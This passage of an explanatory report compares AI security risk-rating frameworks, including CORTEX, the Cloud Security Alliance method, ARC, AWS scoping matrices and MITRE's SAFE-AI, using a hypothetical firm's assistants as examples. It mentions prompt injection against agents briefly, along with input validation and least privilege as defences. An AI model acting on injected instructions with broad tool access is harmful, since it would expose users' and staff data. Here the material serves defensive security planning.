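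To test whether the program could detect changes, they also made 33 alterations to the agents' records, such as adding a tool, expanding a permission, removing an approval step or switching off logs. The program detected all 33 and identified each type correctly. The test was easy, because each alteration changed a field that the program was built to compare. The program would not detect a client's surveyor joining a staff chat channel unless somebody updated the record.

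The comparison is probably more useful than the score. A team could run it before every release and require a reviewer to approve any new permission. The reviewer would see "this agent can now send email" instead of a score that rose from 52 to 57.

### AWS's matrices sort by something else

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes two *scoping matrices* that group systems so that owners can see which security work applies. People may mistake the matrices for scales of exposure.

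The first matrix classifies AI use by who owns and trains the model. Its five groups, in order, are using a consumer chatbot, buying business software with AI in it, building on someone else's model, adapting a model with one's own data, and training a model from scratch. Tarnbrook built its assistant on a model someone else had trained, so it belongs in the middle group at all four stages.

The second matrix groups agents by how freely they can act. In the lowest group, the system can't change anything. In the next, a person approves its actions. In the third, a person starts the task and the agent carries it out alone, and in the highest, the agent can start tasks itself. The handbook assistant belongs in the lowest group. The travel assistant belongs in the second if someone approves its bookings and in the third if not, and putting it on a public website doesn't change its group.

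Both matrices reasonably leave out access, because they measure other things. If a bank trained its own model and let only six analysts use it, the system would be at the top of the first matrix but possibly in the internal tier. Similarly, a low position in either matrix is not evidence that few people can attack the system.

### The evidence behind the numbers

Ideally, a framework gives higher ratings to systems that turn out to have more or worse incidents, and different reviewers using it give the same system similar ratings. None of the four AI frameworks that produce a rating reports testing for either.

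*CORTEX* comes closest to the first, because it bases likelihood on more than 1,200 reports in the public AI Incident Database. Prompt injection accounts for 42 of them and gets the maximum likelihood score of 5. But the number of reports depends on how many systems are in use and on what journalists and researchers notice, and failures inside companies often stay private, so it can't be read as a failure rate. Building a score from past incidents also doesn't show that it predicts new ones.

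A simulation in the same paper repeats the calculation many times with slightly different inputs. For prompt injection, 90% of the results are at or below 0.771, close to the original 0.756. Small changes to the inputs therefore make little difference to the result, but the simulation doesn't test whether the inputs or weights were right.

Dutta and Moharir compared their formula with a second one of their own. The two formulas ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. But they gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", in only 46% of cases. No human reviewers took part. The comparison suggests that the rankings are more dependable than the labels. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to prioritise reviews, not to certify agents.

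Liu and colleagues admit that ARC's scores are subjective, and their own examples depart from the rubric. They give agents that make payments a 1 for action authority, although the rubric gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. They also give assistants that answer customers' questions a 1 for blast radius, although anything public-facing should get a 3. If they had followed the rubric, both could have been high risk instead of medium. A busy manager will probably apply the definitions no more carefully than the people who wrote them.

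Scorers can also disagree when they use CVSS, which has been in use for decades and has much more detailed definitions than any of these frameworks. For example, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak different CVSS scores.

The frameworks' designers set the weights. *CORTEX* lets organisations change its weights, which is sensible but means two companies' scores may not be comparable. The Alliance avoids explicit weights by multiplying four equal factors, but treating them as equal is also a choice. ARC in effect gives all the weight to the highest-scoring dimension.

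A single number also doesn't show the reason for the rating. In the Cloud Security Alliance's method, a highly autonomous agent with broad access to an unimportant system could score 1 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. A passive adviser in a critical system could score 3 × 1 × 1 × 3, which is also 9. The agent needs tighter permissions, while the adviser mainly needs to give accurate advice and have a backup. The Alliance therefore recommends keeping all four scores and the reasons for them.

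Tarnbrook can test agreement itself by having two people who haven't discussed the assistant score it separately, then compare their answers line by line. If one person scores a line 1 and the other scores it 3, as happened with the handbook assistant's blast radius, the difference is worth discussing. Tarnbrook would learn more about the rating's reliability this way than by calculating it to a second decimal place, and the test takes perhaps an hour.

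### From a rating to a list of controls

In the Alliance's approach, the rating determines how much of its AI Controls Matrix an organisation applies. The matrix contains more than 240 control objectives in 18 areas, such as access management, model security and incident response.

A low-risk system needs basic controls, including limits on who can use it, data protection and a rough check of its answers. A medium-risk system also needs detailed logs, tests against deliberate attacks and a plan for AI incidents. A high-risk system needs every relevant control, with an independent audit at least once a year and a way for people to stop it. In the Alliance's example, an organisation applies 150 controls to a medium-risk system and every control to a high-risk one. An organisation that leaves out a control for a medium- or high-risk system should write down why.

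This spares a marketing team from completing 240 checks for a tool that drafts slogans. But the rating is a better guide to how much work to do than to which work matters. For example, Tarnbrook could spend months on audits and documents for its website assistant before anyone asked why the assistant can open staff mailboxes.

In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) start from threats instead of scoring exposure. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. For each threat, they list relevant controls from NIST's general security catalogue, separately for the model, its data, the software platform and the surrounding infrastructure. They identify 100 controls that AI may affect, and they leave NIST's existing step for categorising systems unchanged.

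Tarnbrook could use its tier to decide which threats to look up first. The pairings below are only a starting point and aren't part of SAFE-AI, but the controls and remaining risks come from SAFE-AI's tables.

| Tier | Threat to look up | Some of the listed controls | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Insider threats | Separation of duties, least privilege, an insider threat programme | Insiders find misuse harder, but not impossible |
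| Hybrid | Compromised outside tools | Checks on suppliers, records of where components came from | An attacker may already have compromised a trusted supplier |
| External | Disclosure of sensitive information | Limits on where data can flow, least privilege | Owners may not find every route by which data can leak |
| Public | Denial of service | Protection against floods of requests | Some extra cost or poorer service |

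Each new tier adds a row and keeps the earlier ones, since employees could still misuse a public system. The column of remaining risks is the most useful feature because it discourages owners from treating a completed list as proof of safety.

Kressel and colleagues' table puts prompt injection under a broader heading about malicious commands and lists input validation as the main control. They warn that attackers may exploit unknown flaws even after careful validation. Validation works well for a date or a postcode but badly for an email, so Tarnbrook would also need to apply least privilege, which the table lists in other rows, by removing the tools that an injected instruction could use.

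A list of controls also needs to say who is responsible for each one. Kressel and colleagues point out that a system's owner and its AI supplier often each carry out part of the same control. They call these "hybrid controls", a term unrelated to the hybrid tier. Unless the owner and the supplier write down who does what, each may assume that the other is checking for stolen credentials.
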